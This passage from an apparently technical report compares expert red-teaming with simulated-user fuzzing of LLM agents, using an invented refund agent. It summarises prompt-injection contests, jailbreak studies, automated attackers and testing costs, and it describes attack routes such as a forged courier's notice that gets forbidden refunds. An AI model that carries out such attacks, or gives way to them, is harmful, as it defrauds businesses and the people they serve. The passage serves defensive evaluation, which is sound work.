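The forecasts by Jones and colleagues have a similar limit. They assume that future messages come from the same source as the test messages, and they leave out attackers who change tactics after each refusal. The largest deployment simulated for these forecasts was only a few thousand times the size of the test set, so a forecast from 1,000 messages to a billion would go far beyond the evidence.

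### What an expert team can report

Experts choose each attack because they think it might work. If they make 300 attempts and none succeeds, that may be better evidence of security than the same result from 300 random messages, but they can't use the 3/*n* rule to estimate a failure rate from it. The team can instead report where it looked, how hard it tried and what stopped it.

He and colleagues produce a map of this kind from ASPIRE's results, which separates confirmed failures from partial successes, failed attempts and routes that nobody has tested. They don't treat a failed attempt as proof of security. A red team could do the same by hand. For the refund agent, part of the map might look like this:

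| Route | Testers | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Late refund, with a forged courier's notice** | 3 | 60 | Confirmed: 7 refunds in 20 replays |
| **Refund above $200 without approval** | 2 | 45 | Failed: the payment system blocked every attempt |
| **Another customer's order** | 1 | 12 | Partial: the agent confirmed that the order exists |
| **Valid refund on day 12** | – | 0 | Untested |

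This map is more useful than a statement that the team covered three of the four rules. The second row suggests that the approval rule is safe only while the payment system enforces it, and the third shows where another day of testing would probably help most. If the team also lists the ideas it didn't have time to try, the next team can start with those.

If the retailer can afford two teams that don't share notes, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many failures both missed. Suppose one team finds 12 failures, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's failures, so it probably found about half of all failures, which suggests a total of 20. Together the teams have found 16, so about four remain. The true number remaining is probably higher, because skilled testers tend to try the same promising attacks first,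 which makes their findings overlap more than they would by chance.

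## Experiments that compare people with automated search

Four studies have compared human and automated attacks on the same language models. People did better in two and automation in the other two. The studies differ in how many people took part, how many attempts each side had and what counted as a success, so we can't tell from their headline figures which method is better.

### A crowd against one run of a search

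In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences for language models. They tested some of these with both an automated search and an online contest with more than 500 participants, using the same scenarios. The search kept an archive of varied attacks and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite them. The scenarios came from AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents that use tools such as email and workplace chat. In each scenario, the attacker plants text where the agent will read it and tries to make the agent do something the user never asked for.

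The contest paid the top seven participants $14,600 in total, from $8,000 for first place to $250 for seventh. It also offered $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, a prize that passed to anyone who found a shorter one. Successful attacks scored 5,000 points minus the number of tokens used. Contestants, unlike a fraudster writing to the refund agent, therefore had a reason to keep shortening attacks that already worked.

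The contestants and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common. At least one contestant succeeded in each, while a single run of the search, with up to 800 queries per scenario, succeeded in 20 (69%). Nasr and colleagues conclude that human experts remain a valuable complement to automation, and that developers can't yet rely on automated methods alone to find every weakness.

The 100% is the combined result of many contestants, however. If each contestant had only a 5% chance of breaking a scenario, 100 people trying independently would have a 99.4% chance of at least one success. The search was run only once, although its results vary a lot between runs. If it had a 69% chance on every scenario, at least one of three independent runs would succeed on about 97% of them. But if it always failed on the same nine scenarios, further runs would add nothing. Nasr and colleagues expect that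 more runs would help significantly, but they didn't include them in the comparison.

Individual contestants did much worse than the crowd. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Three people are too few to represent expert testers, and these three were probably more motivated than most.

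Nasr and colleagues list several reasons for caution. The contestants ranged from experts to beginners, some of whom may have sent the same thing repeatedly, so judging people by the average contestant would make them look weak. People also put more effort into some scenarios than others, while the search had the same budget for each. Finally, a program can send hundreds of queries while a person is still composing one. As a group, people needed fewer queries to succeed, so a comparison per query tends to favour them, while a comparison per hour tends to favour the program.

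The task was also harder for people in one respect. To score in the contest, they had to achieve the harmful goal and let the agent finish the user's original request, while the search only had to achieve the harmful goal.

### Players who write scripts

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, reached the opposite result with data from Crucible, a free website where people practise attacking AI systems. A player might have to get a chatbot to reveal a secret it has been instructed to protect. Players can type into a chat window or write a script that sends messages automatically. Between February 2024 and March 2025, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges that involved language models.

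Each success rate is the share of user-challenge pairs in which the user solved the challenge. Users succeeded in 69.5% of the 347 pairs that involved any automation and 47.6% of those attempted entirely by hand. Within the automated group, the success rate was 76.9% for the 160 pairs that relied on automation alone and 63.1% for the 187 that mixed scripts with manual work.

The mixed group probably contains many players who got stuck, because a player whose first script works has no reason to try anything else. The last two figures therefore don't show that human involvement makes a script less effective. The study also credits every mixed success to automation, even though a person may have written the winning message.

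In the study, users with automation had the higher solve rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, so their advantage doesn't come simply from choosing easier ones. Some of those comparisons include only one or two users with automation, but the pattern is fairly consistent.

The data can't separate the effect of automation from the effects of skill and persistence. Players chose whether to write scripts, and those who did were probably better programmers and more determined to win. The study also used persistence to identify automation. It labelled a session as automated if it contained more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within a minute, and as manual if it contained ten or fewer. A statistical classifier and two language models labelled the less obvious sessions, and the classifier relied most on the number of requests. Someone who gave up after three messages would therefore count as a manual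 failure.

Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, and manual sessions averaged 8. Across the whole website, 1.97% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had a 2% chance, a session of 8 attempts would succeed at least once 15% of the time, and a session of 472 would almost always succeed, even if the script wrote no better messages than the person. The script's advantage would then come from making more attempts, which is still useful to a tester but doesn't show whether a program can write better messages than a person.

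Players who solved challenges by hand were often faster than those who used automation. Mulla and colleagues put the difference at about five times, but the median times they give, 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation, differ by a factor of nearly eight. They warn that this comparison is biased, because players don't write scripts for challenges they can solve in two minutes. The times for individual challenges are even less reliable, since the paper gives a manual solving time for one challenge that, according to its table, nobody solved by hand.

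All the study's authors worked for Dreadnode, which runs Crucible and sells automated testing, so the company had a commercial interest in the result. The study's headline figure also includes the 187 mixed cases in which people did part of the work.

### Counting both studies in the same way

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and the measurements are valid. In their example, one attack method scored 89% and another 31%. The first score came from getting 392 responses to each harmful request and counting a success if the best one was harmful. The second came from a single response to each request. A request with a 1% chance of getting a harmful response on each try has a 98% chance of getting at least one in 392 tries, so the first method could have scored higher without being any better.

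The contest and the Crucible data have the same problem. Nasr and colleagues' 100% is the share of scenarios in which anyone succeeded, while Crucible's 47.6% is the share of challenges that individual players solved. Both papers contain enough detail to recalculate some of the results in the other's units:

| What counts as a success | AgentDojo: people | AgentDojo: search | Crucible: by hand | Crucible: with automation |
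|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anyone succeeds** | 100% | 69% (one run) | 93% (28 of 30) | 97% (29 of 30) |
| **One person or run succeeds** | 75% for the best of three, under 69% for the others | 69% | 47.6% | 69.5% |

In the first row, the gap on Crucible almost disappears. Players working by hand collectively failed to solve only two challenges, and players using automation failed to solve one. Many more people worked by hand, which raised their total, just as crowd size helped the AgentDojo contestants. In the second row, people lose most of their lead on AgentDojo. The studies therefore disagree much less than it seems from their headlines. A crowd can break nearly everything, but one person may do better or worse than one run of an automated search.

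Measuring success by a third unit, the individual submission, would make people look far weaker. The contest tables for AgentDojo cover 30 combinations of a model and a defence, and in 23 of them fewer than 10% of the contestants' submissions succeeded. These figures and the 100% are both correct, so a company could report the low rates to make its defence look strong, and an attacker could report the 100% to advertise.

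Whether crowd or individual results are more useful depends on the decision the retailer is making. The refund agent is on a public website, where thousands of people can try to cheat it and share whatever works, so a crowd's results are more useful for judging how long a weakness would stay hidden. The results of individual people and runs are more useful for deciding whether to hire one expert for a week or run one search.

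### When one side has more turns or more practice

Other comparisons gave one side an advantage that had little to do with being human or automated. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced red-teamers to attack four language model defences, using 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. Each tester had at most 30 minutes per request and couldn't see the others' attempts. A second tester tried if the first got only a partial answer, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected a claimed success. A language model made the final check on each claimed success.

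Li and colleagues also ran six automated attacks against three of the defences, and counted a request as a success if any of the six worked. The human success rate was still 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher. Successful human attacks took about 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence.

However, people could hold a conversation with the model, while all six automated attacks had to succeed with a single message. About 92% of the successful human attacks used more than one turn. The experiment shows that a defence can resist single messages and still fail over several turns. It doesn't show that exploiting this weakness requires a person, because no automated attack was allowed more than one message. Two of the automated attacks also had the advantage of using the model's internals, which people could not see.

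Li and colleagues say that their results are neither a one-to-one comparison nor proof that people are superior, and that human testing cost orders of magnitude more. Most of them work at Scale AI, which red-teams models for clients, so here too the company sells the method that did best. The models tested are also old, and the automated attacks predate the trained attackers of 2026.

One of their observations that may have held up better is that people had more success against a defence called CYGNET than against one called RR, although CYGNET had been more robust against automated attacks. The automated results for CYGNET came from an earlier paper with a different set-up, so the reversal is tentative. If it is real, a developer who picks the defence with the best automated score could be picking the weaker one against people.

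#### The 2026 comparison

Automation had its largest lead in the newest comparison. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red, its trained attacker, succeeded on 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. Both attacked GPT-5.1. The scenarios were copied from the Gray Swan contest of late 2025, and GPT-Red had not trained on them.

The unit is unclear here as well. OpenAI describes the figures as shares of scenarios, while Wallace and colleagues, in the paper on the same test, call them average attack success rates. The 13% seems to be how often a typical human attack worked, rather than the share of scenarios that the whole crowd could break. In the original contest, Dziemian and colleagues counted 8,648 successes among 67,634 submissions across all the models, which is also about 13%, though the match may be a coincidence because GPT-5.1 was only one of those models. If 13% is the success rate of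 a typical human attack, GPT-Red did far better than the average entry from a crowd of mixed ability, but the test doesn't show how it compares with the whole crowd or its best members.

OpenAI also trained GPT-Red with about as much computing power as it uses for the later training of a GPT-5 model. GPT-5.5, which didn't have GPT-Red's training, did about as well as people when it had to write its attack without trying it on the target. It did significantly better when it could test its drafts first, so a developer without OpenAI's resources could still get some of the benefit.

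Wallace and colleagues then replayed the contest's human attacks against the newer GPT-5.6. None of them worked, although the automatic grader wrongly marked one as a success. GPT-Red, which could adapt its attacks to the new model, still succeeded in just under 4% of attempts. The human attacks were months old and nobody could revise them, so this result does not show that GPT-Red is better than people. A fair comparison would use people who can adapt their attacks to GPT-5.6. The contest could supply them, since it now runs regularly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between the end of 2025 and August 2026.

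### Attackers compared with attackers

All four studies compare attackers with other attackers, so they cover only the tests in the opening table that imitate an attacker, not those that imitate an ordinary user. They can help the retailer decide who should try to get the courier's notice past its agent, but they don't show whether an expert or a simulated customer is more likely to discover that the agent refunds the walking boots on day 41.

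These experiments also leave out much of what experts do. In the AgentDojo, HarmBench and GPT-Red tests, the researchers chose the harmful goal beforehand, and the attacker only had to reach it. Crucible's challenges also have a fixed solution. Nobody could earn credit for noticing a kind of harm the organisers had not thought of, or a weakness outside the conversation, such as the outdated video software that Microsoft's team found. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that GPT-Red's lead doesn't make it universally better, because people may find new scenarios or classes of attack.

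No published study appears to run expert red-teaming and simulated-user fuzzing on the same application, and comparing separate studies is a poor substitute. Feffer and colleagues found that instructions for human red-teamers tend to be long and specific to one field, while those for automated attackers tend to describe harm in general terms. People also usually test through a chat window and concentrate on systems that don't act through tools, while automated attackers connect directly to a wider range of systems. If one study reports that experts found more medical errors and another reports that programs found more tool misuse, the difference may come entirely from what each side was told to look for and what it could reach.

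### What a fair comparison would need

A study of experts and simulated users should include all four kinds of test, so that each comparison changes only one thing. Suppose each group of testers finds this many distinct confirmed failures in the refund agent, averaged over several teams or runs:

| | Imitating an attacker | Imitating an ordinary customer |
|---|---|---|
| **People** | 9 | 7 |
| **Program** | 6 | 10 |

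In a study with only experts and simulated users, the experts would find 9 failures and the simulated users 10, so the two methods would look about equal. The full table shows that people are better at attacking and that the program is better at playing customers. The retailer could also learn from the full table, but not from the two-group study, that replacing its experts with an attack search would mean finding three fewer failures.

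#### The same target, brief and budget

Every group should test the same frozen copy of the refund agent, with the same tools, filters and invented orders, and nobody should fix anything until all testing ends. The people and the program in every group should get the same written brief, including the full refund policy. If the experts have the rule that refunds above $200 need approval and the search program doesn't, the study will partly measure the value of having that rule.

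Equal budgets are harder to arrange, because three hundred conversations might take a team of experts two weeks and a program less than an hour. The simplest rule is to give every group the same amount of money and record the hours and conversations it uses. Researchers can then plot each group's distinct confirmed failures against its spending. Experts might be ahead after $1,000 and behind after $10,000, or the other way round, and a single final total would not show this.

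The study also needs a simple baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 attack methods and sent each one, undisguised, 50 times to one of the models tested in that comparison. With the model's randomness turned up, 83% of the requests produced at least one response that counted as a success. The best method in the earlier comparison had reached 88%, although with a slightly different judge. The retailer's equivalent would be a short list of plain requests for late refunds, sent repeatedly until the budget is spent. If the experts and the automated search find no more than this baseline does, neither the experts' skill nor the search method has added anything.

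#### Several teams and several runs

Comparing one team with one run can't support a general conclusion, because people differ in skill and a search can take a different path each time. Suppose three expert teams each find more failures than any of three simulated-user campaigns. If the methods were equally effective, such a complete split, in either direction, would still happen by chance 10% of the time. With four teams and four campaigns, it would happen about 3% of the time. Four of each is therefore close to the minimum, and can detect only a large difference. The teams also need to work without sharing notes, and each campaign needs to start afresh from a different random seed.

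The researchers should compare one team with one campaign that has the same budget. They can also report what all four teams found together, provided they compare it with what all four campaigns found together. The AgentDojo comparison was flawed because it compared a whole crowd with one run.

#### One way of judging all the findings

The same people should judge the findings from every group, using the policy and the tool log, without knowing who found what. Judges can often guess that a rambling, misspelled complaint came from a person, so a neutral editor could help by reducing each finding to the rule, the agent's action and the relevant log entries. The judges should then replay every finding the same number of times and merge duplicates across all the groups so that each flaw counts once.

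If an automated judge does the first sorting, the researchers must measure its errors separately for each group. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that some attacks make a model produce nonsense, which a judge can mistake for a successful attack. That mistake would inflate the failure count for the attack search but not for the polite simulated customers. A judge designed to catch attacks might also overlook an ordinary failure, such as a customer on day 12 who never gets her refund.

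The questions researchers choose can also be invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that the earlier comparison had treated as forbidden political uses of a chatbot. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in only one case. For the refund agent, someone who knows the refund policy should confirm before the study begins that each scenario has a right and a wrong outcome.

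#### Known faults and real customers

Researchers can't tell what all the groups missed by counting what each one found, so they could plant some faults in the test copy. One might make the agent count the 30 days from the order date instead of the delivery date, so that it turns away customers with valid claims. Another might make it show an order to anyone who has the order number. A group that finds 8 of 12 planted faults has missed a third of them. The person who plants the faults should have no part in the testing and should include some that only an attacker would exploit and some that mainly affect honest customers. The result will still depend on which faults that person thinks of, so the study should report planted and natural faults separately.

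Another problem is that simulated customers may find failures that real customers rarely encounter. A small trial with real customers would help with this. In 300 real conversations, a failure that affects 1% of customers has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once. If the simulated customers found ten failures but missed four common ones that appeared in the trial, their lead over the experts would look much less impressive. The trial must not put customers' money at risk, so the retailer would need an employee to check each decision before it took effect.

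The study also covers only one application, the retailer's agent. Experts might do better on a medical assistant, where mistakes are hard to recognise, and simulated users might do better on a tutor, where ordinary pressure causes most of the failures. Researchers should repeat the comparison on several products before anyone applies the results to a new one.

Finally, the researchers should record which failures each group found as well as how many. Suppose an expert team finds 9 failures, a simulated-user campaign finds 10, and only 2 appear on both lists. Together they have found 17 different failures. If a second expert team also finds 9 but shares 6 with the first, the two expert teams have found only 12. Adding the simulated users to one expert team would therefore reveal more failures than adding another expert team, and this could be true even if the campaign had found fewer failures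 than either expert team.

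## What a confirmed failure costs

Most of an expert team's budget goes to people's time during the tests, while most of a simulated-user campaign's budget goes to building the test beforehand and checking what the judge flagged afterward. Fees for running the models are the easiest cost to look up but can be a small share of the total.

### What the money pays for

Both approaches have the same five kinds of cost, in very different proportions:

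| Cost | Expert red-teaming | Simulation-based fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparation** | Setting the scope, recruiting testers, writing the briefing, making a test copy of the application | Making the test copy, building the simulator, writing scenarios, testing the judge |
| **Producing each test** | Testers' hours | Model fees |
| **Checking** | Replaying and grading what testers report | Reading and replaying what the judge flags |
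| **Removing duplicates** | Comparing the testers' notes | Sorting what may be hundreds of versions of one failure |
| **Repeating after a change** | Booking testers again | Updating the scenarios and running the campaign again |

One formula covers a single round of either kind of testing:

cost per distinct confirmed failure = (preparation + tests × (cost per test + share flagged × cost per check)) / distinct confirmed failures

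The cost per check includes the time spent comparing a finding with earlier ones. Duplicates therefore raise the cost of a round without increasing the number of failures that cost is divided by.

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, use a similar formula for security flaws in ordinary software. They divide the total cost of generating and validating reports by the number of confirmed flaws. They include validation because nobody can act on a report that may be false. Separate terms cover the cost of showing how much damage a flaw could do, preparing a repair, and reviewing and releasing it. The formula above only includes costs up to confirmation, so the retailer would have to pay extra for repairs.

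### The refund agent's bill

Suppose the retailer pays for one round of expert testing and two identical simulated-user campaigns. All the figures are invented:

| | Experts | First campaign | Second campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Preparation** | $10,000 | $20,000 | – |
| **Producing tests** | $50,000 in fees | 10,000 conversations at $0.20: $2,000 | $2,000 |
| **Checking** | Included in the fees | 500 flags at $25: $12,500 | $12,500 |
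| **Total** | $60,000 | $34,500 | $14,500 |
| **New distinct confirmed failures** | 40 | 60 | 10 |
| **Cost per failure** | $1,500 | $575 | $1,450 |

The experts' fees pay for 400 hours at $125 an hour, or ten hours per failure. They read each reply as it arrives and replay whatever looks wrong, so their fees also cover checking the failures.

In each campaign, the judge flags 5% of the conversations. Checking a flagged conversation costs $25 on average, which is half an hour of an employee's time at $50 an hour. Some false alarms take two minutes to dismiss, while a real failure may need 40 replays and a search through the tool log.

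Checking the judge's flags costs more than six times as much as running the conversations. In the first campaign, eliminating model fees would lower the cost per failure only from $575 to $542, while a judge that raised half as many flags and still caught every failure would lower it to $471. A retailer that can fund only one improvement should probably improve the judge.

The formula also leaves out the cost of having people review a sample of the conversations that the judge passed. If two people each read 200 of them at five minutes per conversation, the review takes about 33 hours in total and costs around $1,700. Including it would raise the first campaign's cost to just over $600 per failure.

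#### The next failure costs more than the average one

The second campaign needs no new preparation, but each new failure costs two and a half times as much as in the first because most of its 500 flags lead to failures the retailer already knows about. Together, the two campaigns found 70 failures for $49,000, or $700 each. A retailer that looked only at this average might order a third campaign expecting to pay $700 for each new failure, when even the ten new failures from the second campaign cost $1,450 each.

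The experts' $1,500 is an average for a first round, and their next ten failures would probably cost more as well. Its similarity to the second campaign's $1,450 therefore doesn't mean that the two methods are equally expensive.

Filtering out duplicate flags before anyone reads them can lower the cost of a later campaign. Suppose a script compares each flag with recorded failures and sets aside 300 of the 500 as repeats. The second campaign then costs $7,000, or $700 per new failure, provided the script discards no new failures.

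After an update to the refund agent, the retailer can also rerun the 70 known failures without repeating a whole campaign. Replaying each failure 20 times at $0.20 per replay costs $280 in model fees, and a script can check many of the results against the payment log. Looking for new failures costs another $14,500. Experts would need less briefing the second time, but the retailer would have to pay most of their fees again.

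#### Serious and trivial failures count the same

Cost per failure doesn't account for severity. Suppose 8 of the 40 failures the experts found are serious, such as disclosing a stranger's order, compared with 3 of the 60 the first campaign found. The experts then cost $7,500 per serious failure and the campaign $11,500, which reverses the ranking.

The value of finding a failure depends on how much it would have cost the retailer in use. If hurried customers win 15 forbidden refunds in every 10,000 conversations, a retailer with 200,000 conversations a month pays 300 of them. At $100 each, that is $30,000 a month, so finding the cause would be well worth $575 or $1,500. Another failure might lose the retailer only one $40 refund a year, yet it also adds one to the formula's denominator.

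The retailer should therefore calculate the cost separately for each grade of severity. With only three serious failures, though, the campaign's cost per serious failure is a very rough estimate. One more failure of that grade would lower it from $11,500 to $8,625.

### The price of one campaign

The $0.20 per conversation is invented, but readers can check it against a real design. A RoleFUZZER campaign has 240 conversations of eight turns, and each turn needs four model calls, one each for the simulated user, the monitor, the application and the judge. That makes 7,680 calls (240 × 8 × 4). Revised messages add at least 600, and the planner adds a few hundred more.

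To turn calls into dollars, suppose that each of the 7,680 calls reads 3,000 tokens and writes 300. The campaign then reads about 23 million tokens and writes 2.3 million. Pesoli and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2026 list prices for three models, which give these totals:

| Model for all four calls | Price per million tokens read / written | One campaign | One conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | $1 / $5 | $35 | $0.14 |
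| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | $3 / $15 | $104 | $0.43 |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | $5 / $25 | $173 | $0.72 |

RoleFUZZER used GPT-5-mini for everything except the application, so its bill was different. Discounts for batch processing and for text the model has already processed can lower these totals, and long reasoning before each reply can raise them. If each call produced 1,500 tokens instead of 300, the cheapest campaign would cost $81. An agent with tools also needs more model calls, because it usually has to process each tool's result before replying.

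The cost of a conversation grows faster than its length, because the model processes the whole conversation so far on every call. Suppose half of the 3,000 tokens are fixed instructions and the other half is the conversation, averaged over eight turns. A 30-turn conversation then costs about $1.11 at the lowest prices, nearly eight times as much as an eight-turn one, although it is less than four times as long. Ghate and colleagues say they stopped at eight turns because of limited computing resources.

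Even so, the model fees are much smaller than the cost of having people check the results. In the campaign against the Qwen tutor, the judge flagged about 200 conversations for clear breaches of academic integrity. At the retailer's rate of $25 per check, reading them all would cost $5,000, compared with $35 to $173 in model fees for the whole campaign. A developer with that many flags would do better to check a random sample and start fixing the problem.

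Rescoring one campaign with a second automated judge takes 1,920 calls, or about $9 at the lowest prices. Ghate and colleagues had two other models rescore every conversation. One agreed with the original judge on 86% of ratings and the other on 79%. A person's time is probably better spent checking ratings the judges disagree on than checking flags chosen at random, but two models can also make the same mistake.

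At these prices, a guided search may save little money. RoleFUZZER's guided search covered 90% of the grid in 116 conversations, while random search needed 193, so guidance saves model fees as long as a guided conversation costs less than about 1.7 times as much as a random one. But at the lowest prices, the 77 conversations saved would have cost only $11, far less than a day of a developer's time. The saving would be larger if people read many of the conversations, or if the retailer runs the campaign after every update.

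### When a cheap test beats a better one

*A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing* (Böhme and Paul, 2015) calculates how much longer a better test can take before random testing becomes more efficient. Their 2014 paper, *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing*, had already presented the main result, and the 2015 paper adds simulations and a way to combine the two methods.

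The model divides all possible inputs to a program into groups. Within a group, either every input reveals the same error or none does. Random testing ignores these groups, so it often returns to one it has already tested. The idealised systematic method picks a new group every time and eventually tests them all. But it first has to analyse the program, so each of its tests, including running it and checking the result, takes *c* times as long as a random one.

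Suppose the refund agent's customers create 100 equally common situations, and the agent behaves the same way throughout each. A random conversation costs $0.20. A planned one, which always reaches a new situation, costs $0.40, so *c* is 2. The average results are as follows:

| Money spent | Situations reached at random | Situations reached by plan |
|---|---|---|
| **$16** | 55 | 40 |
| **$32** | 80 | 80 |
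| **$40** | 87 | 100 |

Random testing reaches more situations at first because it runs twice as many conversations and few of them are repeats. Later, most of its conversations are repeats, and planned testing catches up. A retailer should therefore test at random if it wants to reach half of the situations, but plan its tests if it wants to reach 95 of them.

In the general case, the groups can be of any size. If the goal is to reach groups that contain a share *x* of all inputs, random testing is faster on average once *c* exceeds

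1 / (*e* × *x* × (1 − *x*))

where *e* is about 2.718 and *x* is at least 63%. For 90% of inputs, the limit is 4.1. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic one must therefore take less than 41. For 99% of inputs, the limit is 37.

The systematic method can lose even below the limit. In the example with equal groups, it loses at 90% if its tests take more than about 2.6 times as long. Böhme and Paul also simulated four ways of dividing 1,000 groups into large and small ones. For 99% of inputs, the systematic method lost in every case once its tests took seven times as long, well below the limit of 37.

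The limit doesn't depend on the size of the program. So if a method's analysis takes longer for larger programs, random testing reaches the goal first, on average, for all programs above a certain size.

#### Rare errors change the answer

The result is different if the goal is to find as many errors as possible with a fixed budget. With *n* as the number of random tests the budget would buy, *k* as the number of groups and *q* as the share of inputs in the smallest group that contains an error, the systematic method can find more errors only if

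*c* ≤ (*n* / *k*) / (1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>)

Böhme and Paul apply the same formula to a program with a million possible paths, the rarest of which occurs once in 100 million random inputs. A random test takes 10 milliseconds, and the tester has one hour to run as many different paths as possible. The systematic tool can be worth using only if each of its tests takes less than about a second, which is 100 times as long as a random test.

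Their simulations gave a similar result when most groups were extremely small. Random testing found fewer than 3 of 20 errors in 10,000 tests. The systematic method could take 100 times as long per test and still find as many.

A tester can also combine the two methods, starting with random tests and switching to the systematic method when the next discovery is likely to take more than *c* random tests. In the refund example, the tester switches after reaching 50 situations. Reaching all 100 this way costs about $34 on average, compared with $40 for the systematic method alone. In most of the simulations, the combination did better than either method alone, and in the rest it did about as well as the better one.

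#### What carries over to experts

Expert red-teaming resembles the systematic method because experts try to make each test useful and each test is expensive. If the retailer's experts hold 1,000 conversations for their $50,000, each conversation costs $50. A simulated conversation costs $1.45, including its share of the checking, so an expert conversation costs about 34 times as much. That is far above the limit of 4.1 times for covering 90% of inputs.

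Experts may still be worth the retailer's money, because the model leaves out much of what they do. It measures success by the share of inputs covered, so a rare situation in which the agent reveals a stranger's address counts for almost nothing. It also assumes that random testing can reach every group and recognise every error. That assumption fails if the simulator never sends three-word messages, or if the judge's instructions don't mention the kind of harm that occurred.

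Other assumptions make the experts look more efficient than they are. The ideal method never tests the same group twice, while human testers drift back to familiar attacks. The ideal method's tests also all take the same amount of time, whereas an expert's tenth discovery is likely to take longer than the first. Böhme and Paul point out that real systematic methods fall short of the ideal in both respects, so their tests have to be even faster.

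The model also applies only if an input that fails once fails every time. For a language model, this means counting each random draw as part of the input, which makes the number of groups enormous.

The figures of 4.1 and 37 therefore can't be used to judge how much an expert may cost, but the reasoning behind them still applies. Hundreds of simulated conversations will usually find a failure that many customers would trigger for less than an expert would charge. Rare failures can justify a much more expensive test. Suppose a failure needs a combination of events that occurs in one of every 100,000 simulated conversations. At $1.45 per conversation, the retailer would spend $145,000 on average to see it once. An expert who suspects the weakness and spends a day on it costs $1,000.

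### Published costs

Most of the detailed cost figures below come from security tests of ordinary software. The figures for AI systems cover only part of the work.

#### AI models and agents

ASPIRE, Google's attack search, had model fees of $0.23 to $2.00 per vulnerability. These fees exclude the cost of the people who built the system and of anyone who would check its results. They also come from benchmark tasks where fixed rules can confirm an attack, which removes most of the cost of checking. A retailer that already had such rules for its payment tool might get close to these prices for forbidden refunds, but not for misleading advice.

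In the experiment by Li and colleagues, a successful attack took human testers 13 to 17 minutes, which would cost roughly $33 to $43 at $150 an hour, excluding time spent on failed attempts. If half of all sessions failed after the full 30 minutes allowed, each success would take about 45 minutes and cost about $113. Finding a new kind of failure in a finished application could take much longer than reaching a set goal.

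Contest prizes are a poor guide to cost because they leave out participants' unpaid hours. In the contest described by Dziemian and colleagues, the prize pool comes to less than $5 per success, counting near-copies as separate successes.

#### A network with planted weaknesses

The lowest detailed figures for ordinary software come from dos Santos (2026), in *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration*. He tested a program that directs language models through an attack on a company network, using a practice network that its makers had deliberately filled with weaknesses. The model fees were:

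| Set-up | Total fees | Confirmed findings | Fees per finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.8 with the program** | $112.40 | 31 | $3.63 |
| **Claude Opus 4.7 with the program** | $89.70 | 29 | $3.09 |
| **Claude Opus 4.6 with the program** | $72.30 | 27 | $2.68 |
| **Claude Opus 4.8 alone** | $148.60 | 18 | $8.26 |

With the program, the oldest model had the lowest cost per finding but also the fewest findings. The newest model cost $40.10 more and produced four more findings, or about $10 for each additional one. Any company with a real network would pay $10 to find another weakness, so choosing the model with the lowest cost per finding would be a mistake.

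For comparison, dos Santos estimates that a junior human tester at $150 an hour would need 8 to 16 hours for similar coverage. That would cost $1,200 to $2,400, or $39 to $77 for each of the 31 findings. He calls the comparison illustrative. Human testers also provide judgement and advice on repairs, and a network full of planted weaknesses makes automation look better than it would on a real one.

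The comparison is also uneven because it sets a person's full rate against model fees alone. If someone at the same rate spent a day checking the 31 findings, the automated cost would rise from $3.63 to about $42 per finding. The program also came with 22 specialised agents for this type of network, and the fees don't include the work of writing them. Pesoli and colleagues warn more generally that engineers who build a tool around known kinds of flaw have already done part of the search, so the tool's results don't show what it would cost to discover something unfamiliar.

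#### Paying for the runs that fail

A cost per finding should include the attempts that found nothing. Pesoli and colleagues discuss Anthropic's claim that the run in which its Mythos Preview model found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system cost less than $50. Nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. The whole campaign had 1,000 runs, cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. If "several dozen" means 24 to 48, each reported finding cost at most $417 to $833 on average, before the cost of checking it.

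Some runs fail for reasons unrelated to the target. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran each of four older models 100 times against the same server, which had three weak services. The share of runs that broke into all three ranged from 25% to 85%, depending on the model. At 25%, each full success costs, on average, four times the price of a run.

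In the same experiment, 39 of the 100 runs with Claude Sonnet 4 stopped early because Anthropic's service was overloaded. An early draft of the paper counted these errors as refusals by the model, and only an audit of the full logs revealed the mistake. A retailer should therefore budget for repeating some runs and for having someone find out why runs stopped.

Erdem also cites an earlier system, RapidPen, that cost $0.30 to $0.60 per run and succeeded 60% of the time on practice targets. That is $0.50 to $1.00 per success, again counting only fees.

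#### Paying people to check

Anthropic's work on the Firefox browser shows how much checking an automated search can create. According to Pesoli and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 scanned nearly 6,000 code files in two weeks, and Anthropic submitted 112 reports to Mozilla, the browser's developer. Mozilla accepted 22 as security flaws and rated 14 of those high-severity. Its staff had about five reports to examine for each accepted flaw, and eight for each high-severity one.

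Neither company has published how many hours the checking took, so Pesoli and colleagues calculate a range. If each report takes an expert half an hour to two hours, at $100 to $250 an hour, checking all 112 costs $5,600 to $56,000. That is $255 to $2,545 per accepted flaw, or $400 to $4,000 per severe one. The tenfold range comes entirely from the assumed hours and rates, but it still supports the pattern in the refund agent's bill, where people's time costs more than the models.

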